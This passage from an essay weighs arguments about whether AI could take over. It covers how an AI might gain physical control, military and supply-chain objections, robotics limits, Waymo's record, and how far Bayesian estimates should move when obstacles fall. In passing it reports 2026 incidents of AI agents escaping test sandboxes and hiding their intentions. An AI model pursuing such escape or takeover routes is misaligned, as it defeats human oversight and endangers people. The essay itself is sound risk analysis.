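An AI might not have to seize physical control, because people might give it control. Karnofsky's default expectation is that people will put AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, perhaps including direct control of robots and weapons. The AIs would mostly behave well until they saw a chance to win. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, discusses AI control of critical infrastructure. It advises readers to look at the world as it is now and "play the video forward", without adding any convenient miracles.

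Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, opens with the observation that AI is already killing people, because armed forces increasingly use it to direct weapons with minimal human oversight. If so, AI can cause physical harm, at least where people have armed it and chosen its enemies.

Some people who teach military officers want to go further. In *Beyond Belief*, an article for the US Army War College, Hill and Gerras (2024) argue for a military AI that makes lethal decisions independently. They admit that most people find the idea frightening, but they distinguish "we should not do it" from "we cannot do it", and they think moral objections have rarely prevented new ways of killing people. Skeptics who expect armies to limit their use of AI on principle have to account for that history. Still, Hill and Gerras are recommending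 a policy, and armies may not adopt it.

Steckler (2026) reports in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that today's "AI-enabled" drones are largely flown by pilots and use narrow AI (software built for one kind of task) rather than the general models that companies such as OpenAI make. People also have to switch the drones on or load them onto catapults. This is compatible with Jacobin's account, because an AI can heavily influence who is killed even if people do all the carrying and launching.

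Whether those people are still in control depends on how much they know and how long they have to think. Sienicki and Sienicki note that recommending an action and carrying it out are different responsibilities, but that routine approval "without meaningful scrutiny offers limited protection". Someone who approves every strike within seconds provides the physical action but little judgment.

A handover must also become hard to undo before it amounts to takeover. On 27 February 2026, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a threat to the national security supply chain and banned it from government contracts. A government willing to throw out one of its leading AI suppliers does not behave as if it were at that supplier's mercy, but it may find the next such decision harder. Sienicki and Sienicki describe organisations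 that keep the authority to shut an AI down but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. Such an organisation would have lost the practical ability to use its authority, even though nobody had taken it away.

### Building robots

If people won't act for an AI and existing machines aren't suitable, someone would have to build better ones. Manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoid robots in 2024, and Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026, a thirty-three-fold rise in two years. Another such rise would bring annual shipments to about 2.7 million in 2028, more than the number of people in the US armed forces, though hardly any products keep growing that fast once they are no longer new.

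The robots' abilities matter more than their number. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman and colleagues say general AI models show an "astonishing ability" to run robots, but they also call the more versatile machines "glitchy". To explain why, they calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements a day.

Hands are a particular weakness of robots. A human hand can move in roughly two dozen independent ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors (Newman, 2026, *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*). Some robot hands now have up to 27 independent movements, and some companies have packed thousands of sensors into a fingertip. But no company has made such tiny sensors tough enough for heavy use, and no robot hand comes close to matching the human hand's flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability all at once. Robots also struggle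 to pick out an object in clutter, and to change plans when a bolt sticks or a child runs into the kitchen.

Newman warns against judging progress by demonstration videos, which may show the one success in a hundred attempts. He finds the recent World Humanoid Robot Games more informative because the public could watch. The few videos he had seen from the Games included impressive feats and many spectacular failures.

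Part of this problem is software, so better AI should help. Newman thinks controlling a robot hand may be as hard as building one. An AI that became very good at robotics could improve the control quickly, but it would still have to find materials for the fingertips and test how long they last. Robots also lack a store of physical experience comparable to the vast collections of books and web pages that language models learned from.

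Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, has shortened his forecast for when robots will be part of daily life. Three years ago he would have said "probably not in my lifetime", a year later he said maybe ten years, and he now says five to ten. Tan works for a company with a stake in the answer, but he is in a good position to know. A skeptic whose case depends entirely on robots being clumsy should probably expect that argument to stop working in the 2030s.

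### Steckler on armed forces

Jake Steckler makes the strongest current form of the objection. As a company commander in the US Army, he was once responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could disable virtually none of this equipment, even if they controlled the whole internet and the power grid.

Steckler grants for the sake of argument that an AI wants to seize power by force. It would then have to capture the armed forces' equipment, build its own arsenal, or get the armed forces to stand down through threats or persuasion. He thinks people who see the incidents of 2026 as the first steps towards such a takeover underestimate how much more it would require.

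The US military has more than two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, in about 80 countries and territories. Its equipment is mostly under guard, needs people to operate it, and has no connection to the internet. Before an AI could capture this arsenal, the military would have to replace much of it with machines that exist only in theory.

Armed forces replace their equipment slowly. Some US cavalry units were still riding horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns made horseback cavalry obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command systems until 2019. Steckler accepts that no single obstacle is insurmountable. But a takeover would need many unlikely things to happen together while the world grew more alert to the danger.

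This argument is much better than the objection that computers have no bodies. It also depends on facts that can be checked, such as whether the helicopters are online.

In a passage that Steckler quotes and rejects, Cotra suggests that agents could come to control an AI company and the development of later AIs, and that by then governments and militaries might fully depend on these systems. Steckler's main reply is that the military is unlikely to give AI that much control. The best answer is that the military could come to depend on AI without replacing any helicopters, since a headquarters can start using new software far sooner than an army can replace its aircraft. A lock that keeps thieves out of a helicopter does not stop its crew from following bad orders. In the incident with the Chinese ship, no AI had to hack the planes, because their crews were acting on a false report.

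Steckler could fairly reply that somebody caught the error, and that misleading a few crews once is very different from persuading two million troops to give up their country. He notes that an order to stand down works only if the troops obey it. An AI that tried this would have to deceive a great many people for a long time, including some whose job is to be suspicious.

Steckler's argument from slowness is more vulnerable, since it supports only a delay. Horse cavalry and floppy disks did eventually go out of use. He says people would become more aware of the risk in the meantime, which may well be true, but then the protection would come from people rather than from the delay itself.

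The headquarters Karnofsky describes might let an AI get around this obstacle. If the AI struck a deal with a government, or grew dangerous enough that others hesitated to attack it, it would not have to defeat the US military. Many small countries survive next to large ones on these terms. But surviving this way would not give the AI control of the world, and it would still have to explain the purpose of its servers to its host.

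The obstacles also compound less than they seem to if one change can remove several at once. A military that let AI run its planning, supplies and communications would weaken many of its defences with a single policy. That policy would be foolish, and Steckler has good reason to think a large, quarrelsome bureaucracy would take years to agree on it.

There is no direct evidence on whether AI can defeat armed forces, because no AI has yet fought an army on its own account. The closest evidence comes from human commanders' use of AI. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) judges that strategic air power failed in the war on Iran even with AI's help. This mildly supports Steckler, since AI did not rescue the campaign. The support is not stronger because Arquilla writes that air power failed "yet again", which suggests that the problem predates the use of AI.

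### Kaveh on supply chains

In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Shahin Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, starts his argument with factories and freight. In his experience, people who predict extinction spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then cover the killing in "two or three vague paragraphs". He thinks this emphasis is backwards, because he finds it easy to believe in superintelligent machines but hard to believe that they would then cause extinction.

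He mainly criticises *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In one of its endings, an AI called Consensus-1 kills everyone in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Kaveh objects that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time. He adds that nobody could prepare a synchronised worldwide attack without being noticed.

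Both objections rest on the claim that a takeover would be unlike a chess game. You can be sure of losing to a much better chess player without knowing how it will happen, and people who expect takeover often reason about superintelligence in the same way. Kaveh replies that "this is not how the physical world works". Unlike someone acting in the physical world, a chess player can see every piece and never has to wait for materials.

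Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* finds a similar problem in the work of Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. They argue that evolution is so complex that nobody, however clever, could predict its specific results. Yet they expect an AI to invent custom life forms and self-replicating factories rapidly once it has understood DNA. Even if designing something is easier than predicting what evolution will design, a designer usually needs experiments to find out whether the thing works.

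Kokotajlo argues persuasively that AIs would not need to build a robot economy in secret. According to the summary of his interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, whoever first built one run by superintelligence would gain enormous economic and military advantages, so countries and companies would want to build one openly. Before there were enough robots, superintelligent AIs might coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. On this account, the AIs would have to hide only their intentions.

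Hiding intentions for years could be difficult too. OpenAI's agents were only trying to pass a test, and they left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. But OpenAI took weeks to realise what the agents were doing. Kaveh's claim that secret coordination is logistically impossible is too strong for this evidence, though it does seem that such coordination would be hard to keep up.

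The best reply on supply chains comes from Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who was arguing against *AI 2027*. In *My response to AI 2027*, he expects a robot economy to develop manufacturing techniques that could make far more things locally, "without the need for global supply chains". If he is right, Kaveh's freight problem shrinks. But Buterin raises this as a reason for hope, because people could use the same techniques to make their own protective equipment locally. Local factories would also still need metals, which have to be mined where the ore is.

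Kaveh's argument supports one of the two predictions in his title better than the other. Slow freight is a strong reason to doubt that a machine civilisation could be ready by 2030, but a much weaker reason for "probably ever", since ships and lorries already move heavy things around the world and nothing stops them from continuing. His essay is also about extinction, whereas an AI that took control and left people alive could use the existing supply chains and their workers.

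### Running without people

Another claim is that AI can keep its own hardware running without human help. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post whose author takes the danger seriously, explains that AIs, unlike people, need a constant supply of electricity. Until robots can do everything the hardware requires, an AI that killed everyone would also kill itself. The post identifies chip factories as the main difficulty.

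There is little evidence against this claim so far. No group of robots maintains a power grid or makes its own replacement parts without people. The machines that Rachman and colleagues describe would do this work poorly, because each would make a hundred mistakes a day with nobody to fix them. Some people who expect takeover reply that a handful of working robots with solar panels could scavenge parts and slowly rebuild. Skeptics answer that the robots and chips would break down within weeks or months if human industry stopped. Nobody has tested this, but the skeptics have the stronger case for now, because every existing robot was made by a supply chain full of people.

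The lack of physical control is therefore a real obstacle to extinction today, at least for an AI that wants to survive after humans are gone. It is less clear that takeover requires an AI to be independent of human labor. According to the forum post itself, an AI could rule without robots by enslaving people. Kings have also ruled while depending on other people to grow their food.

But people have sometimes overthrown their kings. An AI that relied on human engineers would, like any unpopular government, have to keep them working and stop them from walking out together. Such walkouts have brought down governments. Takeover means control that humans cannot reverse, not just a period of very bad rule. An AI that still needed people to repair its power stations might seize control but find it hard to keep.

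## Why do some obstacles give way while others hold?

A few years ago, containment and the need for human labor both looked like solid obstacles to AI takeover. In 2026 AI agents got out of the test environments of several companies, but no group of robots can run a power grid without people. To tell in advance which obstacles will hold, we need to know why people misjudge obstacles and what each one blocks.

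### Generalising from familiar machines

Turing (1950), in a paper on whether machines can think, described objections from people who accept everything machines have done so far but say "you will never be able to make one to do X". His examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, learning from experience and enjoying strawberries and cream. People usually gave no reason for these claims. Turing guessed that they had seen thousands of machines in their lives, nearly all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different, and had concluded that machines have to be like that.

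Generalizing from the machines we have seen goes wrong when they all share a limitation that can change. Turing thought this limitation was often memory. He took the complaint that machines lack variety in their behaviour to be a complaint about storage, since machines that could store even a thousand digits had been very rare until shortly before he wrote. A cheap phone now holds more than a hundred billion digits. Someone who had carefully studied every machine of the 1930s would have known almost nothing about machines with much more memory. Turing compared such reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

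Although generalising from experience is often sensible, as in Alan Turing's example of a burnt child who avoids fire, a skeptic who goes from "the machines we have can't do this" to "no machine can" has to give a reason why machines that nobody has built yet must share the limit. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence that machines could originate anything, and that this didn't show they never would.

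### Drexler on ways round

A real obstacle can also matter less than it appears to. In *The Bypass Principle*, Drexler (2025), an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that people overrate obstacles because they can see them. He points out that existing obstacles are concrete, whereas most ways around them don't exist yet. "Skewed judgment follows," he writes, because people are comparing detailed difficulties with a vague hope.

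Drexler's examples range from a single job, to the way people work together, to a whole organisation. A programmer specifies, designs, writes, tests and debugs software, and may also manage people. AI can take over several of these tasks long before it can replace the programmer. Developers and users now spend a lot of time working out what a program should do, one conversation after another. Drexler expects AI systems to hold many such conversations at once and reconcile the results. A manufacturer may refuse to change, but its customers care mainly about what it delivers, so a more flexible rival can take its place without anyone having to reform it. He adds that AI can help look for bypasses, which should make them easier to find.

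These are mostly forecasts about business, so they are weak evidence about takeover. We can also infer from the principle which way people's judgment will err, but not by how much. And a bypass has obstacles of its own, which are even harder to see because nobody has tried it. For example, The Week's *Tech leaders promised we'd be riding in driverless vehicles by now* describes a prototype highway that the Radio Corporation of America built in the 1950s, with wires in it that could control a car's steering and speed. This avoided the need for a car that could see, but the wires would have cost up to $200,000 per mile of lane, and officials balked.

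### Trends that outlive their causes

The researcher Lizka Vaintrob has described the same mistake in arguments about trends. Some people predict that a rising curve will keep rising. Others reply that whatever is driving it must run out, because there is no more room on the chip for transistors, say, or no more good text to train AI on. The second group is often right about that particular cause, but then something neither group had mentioned takes over, and the curve continues much as the first group naively predicted.

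Progress from any one cause tends to follow an S-curve, which starts slowly, climbs steeply and then flattens. Vaintrob suggests that a long rise is often a stack of these curves, each starting as the last one flattens. She thinks this happens because the causes we can name are only part of the explanation and often depend on something more durable, such as the money to be made. If people badly want more computing power, they will look for another way to get it when the old one stops working. She recommends giving some weight to the simple forecast that a trend will continue, even when its known causes are running out. She doesn't recommend relying on that forecast alone, since epidemics end and babies' rapid early growth slows.

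The blogger titotal asked why each replacement should turn up exactly when it is needed. Vaintrob's account predicts a series of S-curves but not how long the flat stretches between them will last, and AI has had "winters" in which progress stalled. Someone else replied that the winters ran from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000, and that they are hard to see on a graph of computer chess performance. Vaintrob said she had never meant that trends continue exactly. Her answer is reasonable but concedes a lot, because a flat stretch of ten or fifteen years would give people much longer to prepare.

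Gregory Lewis, another participant, argued that every exponential trend must end because the universe is too small for it to continue. A population of a thousand people growing by 0.9% a year would, after about 20,000 years, have as many members as there are atoms in the observable universe. We can therefore be confident that a trend will flatten at some point, but it is very hard to tell where until it has.

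Early growth can look almost the same whether a limit is near or far. Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and at first double every year, but one will level off at a thousand and the other at a million. After five years they are at about 31 and 32, a difference that any noise in the measurements would hide. After ten years they are at about 506 and 1,023, and the first is halfway to its limit. A forecaster who predicted in year five that both would soon level off would have been right about the first and wrong about the second, on nearly the same evidence.

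Lewis leaned slightly towards expecting trends to flatten sooner rather than later. He thought that knowing how something works is usually a much better guide than a default expectation either way, but he wasn't sure this was true of AI. World population is a cautionary example. One participant said that predictions of an end to its exponential growth had a notoriously bad record. Another answered that the growth rate peaked sixty years ago, and that the total has since risen roughly linearly, by about a billion people every twelve years.

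### How many routes does it block?

Whether an obstacle stops an AI also depends on how many other ways it has to achieve the same goal. Suppose an AI could gain physical control in four ways: hiring people, commandeering machines, accepting control that people hand over, and building robots. If each has an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that all four fail is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the chance that at least one works is 59%.

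Suppose there are four independent routes, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If a skeptic proves that one route is hopeless, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Blocking a second route lowers it to 36%, a third to 20%, and the fourth to zero.

A single obstacle is decisive only if it lies on every route. Suppose every route also requires the AI to hide its intentions until it is too late to stop it, and the AI has a 10% chance of doing so. Its chance of success is then 10% of 59%, or about 6%, and can't rise above 10% however many more routes anyone thinks of. Skeptics would do better to look for an obstacle like this than to rule out the routes one at a time.

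I made these numbers up, and both sides can misuse the method. The 59% assumes the routes are independent. If an alert public would defeat all four, and nothing else would defeat any of them, the chance falls back to 20%. Each route is also a chain of steps, as Michael Shermer says of doomsday stories in general. A route with five steps, each with a 70% chance of working, has only a 17% chance. Anyone can also get a large total by listing enough routes. Ten independent ones at 5% each give 40%, so whoever lists them should have to explain why each deserves even 5%.

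The skeptic's list of routes to takeover, by contrast, may be too short, and blocking every route on it does not block the ones nobody has thought of. Turing wrote of the search for laws of human behaviour that we know of no circumstances in which we could say "We have searched enough". The same is true of the search for routes to takeover, unless the skeptic has an argument that also covers the undiscovered ones.

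### Jobs that need every step

Several routes help when any one of them is enough, but when a job needs all its parts, the part that is hardest to improve matters most.

If AI can speed up 90 hours of a 100-hour job and does that part ten times faster, the job takes 9 + 10 = 19 hours, which is about five times faster. Even if AI does its part instantly, the other ten hours remain, so the job goes only ten times faster. In general, if a fraction *f* of a job cannot be sped up, the whole job can go at most 1/*f* times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

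Drexler does the same calculation as the people who stress slow steps but draws the opposite conclusion. He writes that if machines can do 90% of some kind of production, each person's effort could go about ten times as far, and that dwelling on the remaining 10% would miss the point. A tenfold speedup would disappoint someone who expected a millionfold one, but it would still be catastrophic for a competitor working at the old speed.

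The slowest step limits how fast a job gets done, but it blocks the job permanently only if AI can't do that step and people won't do it.

### Economists on weak links

Economists have worked this idea out in the most detail. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones start from William Baumol's 1967 observation that fast-improving industries, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy while slow-improving ones grow. They conclude that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

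A toy version of their model has two tasks, done in amounts *a* and *b*, with

output = 1 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*).

If *a* and *b* are both 1, output is 0.5. Multiplying *a* by ten raises output only to 0.91, and making *a* infinite raises it only to 1, the amount of the neglected task, *b*. By the same reasoning, since software is about 2% of the US economy, an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

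Aghion and colleagues list three kinds of bottleneck that AI might not resolve. Some essential task may resist automation. Good ideas may get harder to find, which would limit the benefit of better searching. AI might improve the fishermen, they write, but "it would not change what is in the pond". The laws of nature also limit some things, whether humans or AI are in charge. Since the Second World War, computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster, while power stations have improved only modestly, and thermodynamics allows them little further gain.

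Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a draft whose numbers may change. In their model, if AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, compared with about 2% over the last century and a half. If the whole economy instead starts to automate as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

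Their historical analysis gives skeptics less support. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. (They asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic".) On this account, weak links have been giving way one after another for seventy years, yet the economy grew slowly because other weak links always remained. Slow overall growth is therefore poor evidence that any particular obstacle will last.

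The argument also assumes that the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Aghion and colleagues show that if they are good substitutes, growth can explode, because whatever is plentiful can make up for whatever is scarce. Growth can also explode if machines learn to do every task. "Poor substitutes" means that there is no bypass, so we can use the model to work out what follows if Drexler is wrong, but not to judge whether he is.

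Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to the economists' view that weak links seriously constrain growth. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, forecasts at least 30% annual growth by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, largely because its author expects automation to come sooner.

For takeover, though, growth may be the wrong thing to measure. Coey (2025) had already pointed out that the whole economy can grow slowly while large parts of it change radically. An AI that became extraordinarily good at breaking into computers would barely show up in the national accounts.

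Charles Jones, an author of both economic models, goes further in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), arguing that weak links slow the benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks". Breaking one link in a chain may be enough to wreck something that needed every link to build. His examples are a bad actor who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Takeover would involve both destruction and upkeep. Breaking a society's ability to resist is partly destruction, and the slowest-step argument gives the skeptic little help with that part. Running the society afterwards requires maintaining power stations and supply chains, where one slow step can delay everything else.

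### The case of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a good test of these ideas because people on both sides put dates on their forecasts. In 2015 a senior executive at the Chinese technology company Baidu said the company would offer them to consumers by 2020, and Toyota and Honda gave the same year, according to AEI's *Your autonomous vehicle ride might take a while*. As IBTimes UK's *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars* reported, the president of Lyft, a ride-hailing company, wrote in 2016 that a fully autonomous fleet would provide most of its rides "within five years", but it did not. Car and technology companies spent an estimated $100 billion on driverless vehicles between 2010 and 2021, according to The Week, so a lack of effort does not explain why the obstacle held.

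In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) revisits twenty predictions that leading executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had reached their deadlines, and none had come true.

Driving is hard to automate in the way Amdahl's law suggests. A program that writes nine-tenths of the code saves a programmer a lot of time, but a car that can handle nine-tenths of the junctions on your way to work still needs a driver. The last tenth contains all the unusual cases. Brooks describes standing in front of an empty Waymo on a steep San Francisco street to stop it squeezing past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load hanging off the back. The car tried three times. He thinks any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round.

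Waymo, Google's sister company, eventually got around the problem by running taxis in areas it had chosen, with remote staff who could help when a car got stuck, rather than selling a car that could drive itself anywhere. In 2018 Brooks had predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By his own reckoning, Waymo had something in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this" eight years early.

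He does not count his prediction as entirely wrong, because people behind the scenes are believed to step in every few miles. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for tasks like closing a door that a passenger has left open. Whether he was wrong depends on what the obstacle was. Waymo can now carry passengers around a city with nobody at the wheel, which is what matters to a taxi driver, but its cars still don't drive without any human help.

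The bypass made human attention the new bottleneck. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm this. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary Waymos blocked one junction after another.

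By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. They show 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warned that the software keeps changing, so data from years ago may reveal little about today's cars.

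But Waymo still drove on freeways in only five of its 13 US operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction closure near San Francisco, and in a separate incident one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year.

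The executives were wrong for a decade, and Brooks, the best-known skeptic, was then eight years off in predicting the thing people actually wanted. The executives had focused on the ninety hours and Brooks on the ten. Hardly anyone seems to have predicted a large, useful service that still gets remote help from humans.

### Telling the two kinds apart

Nobody has a reliable test for which obstacles will hold, but some are clearly less likely to hold than others. A skeptic should first ask whether the obstacle would apply to a machine that nobody has built yet. Thermodynamics would still limit a new power station, but a new robot might not be as clumsy as today's.

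Obstacles are also easier to overcome when failed attempts have few consequences. OpenAI's agents could try hundreds of ways into a server and pass on whatever worked, and one success was enough. Waymo can't learn to cross a junction by trial and error, because its cars could hit pedestrians. Software obstacles therefore tend to give way faster than those involving physical structures or people. This helps an AI attempting a takeover less than it might seem, because people would notice a failed attempt and might not allow a second.

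People can strengthen or abandon the obstacles they maintain, which they can't do with the laws of physics. California took the freeways back in a day, and OpenAI strengthened its defences after a near miss in July. But OpenAI also let its sandbox lapse because it was a nuisance. An obstacle that costs its owners money every day is unreliable, however strong it is when they maintain it.

By these standards, the sandbox was never likely to hold, and an AI's need for human labour is much more likely to. If machines can do only nine-tenths of the work of running a power station, the station will still stop when nobody does the rest. But this need blocks only the routes to takeover in which the AI tries to do without people.

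## How far should an estimate move when an obstacle falls?

Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of AI takeover at 2%, partly because she trusts test environments to contain AI agents, and then reads that agents have escaped from one. She should probably raise her estimate, but 2.1%, 4%, or 17% could be right, depending on what she already believed.

### Bayes' rule

A 2% estimate means she expects AI to take over in 20 of 1,000 futures she considers equally likely. Suppose agents escape the test environment in all 20 of those futures and in half of the other 980. When she learns that agents have escaped, she can rule out the futures in which they didn't. That leaves 20 + 490 = 510 futures, so her new estimate is 20/510, or about 4%. If she had expected an escape in only a tenth of the futures without a takeover, 20 + 98 = 118 would remain, and her new estimate would be 20/118, or about 17%.

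Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, gets the same answers in one step. It works with odds. A 2% chance is 20 futures against 980, or odds of 1:49, and the rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if takeover is coming divided by its probability if takeover isn't coming. If an escape is twice as probable when takeover is coming, the skeptic's odds go from 1:49 to 2:49, a probability of 2/51, or about 4%. If an escape is ten times as probable, the odds go to 10:49, a probability of 10/59, or about 17%.

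A ratio of 10 is strong evidence, but it would still leave her thinking takeover is unlikely. She would need a ratio of 49 to reach even odds. The same evidence moves someone further if they start nearer 50%. A ratio of 2 raises the skeptic's estimate by two percentage points, but it raises an estimate of 30% (odds of 3:7) by 16 points, to 46% (6:7). Two people can therefore agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still each think the other is reacting wrongly to it.

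### What fixes the ratio

The ratio depends on how surprising the failure was to the skeptic, and on how much of her confidence rested on the obstacle.

Her estimate can rise more if she thought the obstacle was unlikely to fall. If she gave it an 80% chance of falling, it falls in 800 of her 1,000 futures. At most, all 20 takeovers are among those 800, so her estimate can't rise above 20/800, or 2.5%. If she gave it only a 10% chance, it falls in 100 futures, and the limit is 20/100, or 20%.

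How close her estimate gets to the ceiling depends on how likely she thought takeover was if the obstacle held. If she thought takeover was impossible while it stood, all 20 takeovers lie in the futures where it falls, and her estimate rises to the ceiling. If she thought an AI could take over just as easily by another route, the takeovers are spread evenly over her futures, and her estimate stays at 2% however surprised she is that the obstacle fell. Most people will be somewhere in between. The table gives the new estimate of a skeptic who started at 2%.

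| Chance she gave the obstacle of falling | She thought takeover impossible while it stood | She gave takeover 1% while it stood | She gave takeover 2% while it stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5% | 2.25% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| 10% | 20% | 11% | 2% |

The incidents of July 2026 should therefore have changed skeptics' estimates by very different amounts. Someone who agrees with Yann LeCun that AIs will have no drive for power never relied much on sandboxes, and can stay close to 2%. But a skeptic who always answered that we would simply keep the AI in a box, and who would have given an escape a one-in-ten chance, belongs in the bottom row and should raise their estimate a lot.

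The size of the update also depends on exactly what failed. OpenAI's sandbox was never fully cut off from the internet. Escapes from that kind of sandbox are probably common in futures without a takeover, so the likelihood ratio can't be very large. An escape from a machine with no connections at all would be much stronger evidence, because hardly anybody expects one.

### Five obstacles in a row

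Few skeptics rely on one obstacle. Steckler, for instance, bases his case on the "compounding unlikelihood" of many obstacles falling together. To see how such skeptics should revise their estimates when obstacles fall, suppose that five must all fall before takeover is possible, and that three of them have just fallen.

Suppose first that each of the five obstacles has a known chance of one half of falling, independent of the others. The chance that all five fall is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. Once three have fallen, the skeptic has learned nothing about the other two, so the chance that both of them fall as well is (1/2)² = 1/4, or 25%.

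Now suppose she doesn't know how strong the obstacles are. They all have the same chance of falling, *p*, but she considers every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Each obstacle on its own still has an even chance of falling, because *p* is a half on average. But the chance that all five fall is now 1/6, or 17%, and it rises to 2/3, or 67%, after three have fallen.

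Those two results need no calculus. Let a computer pick *p* at random between 0 and 1, then pick another random number for each obstacle, and count an obstacle as fallen if its number is below *p*. Each obstacle then falls with probability *p*, as it should. All five fall only if *p* is the largest of the six numbers. Any of the six is as likely as any other to be the largest, so the chance is 1/6. In the same way, three particular obstacles all fall only if *p* is the largest of four numbers, which has a chance of 1/4. So among the cases in which those three have fallen, the share in which the other two fall as well is

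(1/6) ÷ (1/4) = 2/3.

(Readers who prefer integrals can check that *p*⁵ averages 1/6 between 0 and 1, and that *p*³ averages 1/4.)

The skeptic's estimate ends up so much higher because each failure is also evidence about the remaining obstacles. Three failures in a row would be unlikely if *p* were 10% but likely if it were 90%, so she should now think *p* is high. By the same method, her estimate of the chance that the fourth obstacle falls rises from 50% to 80%.

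Measured in odds, the skeptic who learns from failures moves about as far as the one who treats the obstacles as coin flips. The skeptic with the coins goes from 1:31 to 1:3, a likelihood ratio of a little over 10. The skeptic with the uniform prior goes from 1:5 to 2:1, a ratio of exactly 10. They end up at 25% and 67% because they started at 3% and 17%. So if a skeptic gets her 3% by multiplying five probabilities of one half, without good reason to think that the obstacles are independent, she has made her worst mistake before any obstacle falls.

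She can fairly reply that weak obstacles tend to fall first. Suppose she had always given three of the five obstacles a 90% chance of falling and the other two a 10% chance, and had treated all five as independent. The chance that all five fall would start at 0.9³ × 0.1², or about 0.7%, and rise to only 1% after the three weak ones fell. The jump to 67% requires obstacles similar enough that whether one falls is evidence about whether the next will.

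All these numbers are illustrations. Nobody knows that there are five obstacles, or has reason to think that a *p* of 5% is exactly as likely as a *p* of 95%. Even with no obstacles left, an AI would still need to have takeover as a goal.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. On Silver's figures, Trump's chance of passing the other two was 25%, but bettors on prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, made this his main example of a kind of reasoning he thinks everyone should avoid.

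Silver's calculation is the coin calculation with a sixth coin added. With a uniform prior instead, he would have started at 1/7, or 14%, and reached 5/7, or 71%, after the candidate survived four stages. That is close to the market's estimate partly by luck, since the bettors had polls and delegate counts to go on. But a candidate who keeps surviving is probably stronger than you thought, and multiplying fixed halves doesn't account for that.

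Yudkowsky finds several mistakes in this style of argument. People often forget that the probability given to each stage has to assume the earlier stages went through. Even those who remember find it hard to imagine how much those earlier successes would have changed their minds. Silver presumably pictured the Trump of August 2015 collecting delegates the following spring, rather than a Trump who had already been winning up to March.

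People also treat stages as compulsory when they can be bypassed. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but as Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out, Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the fight never took place.

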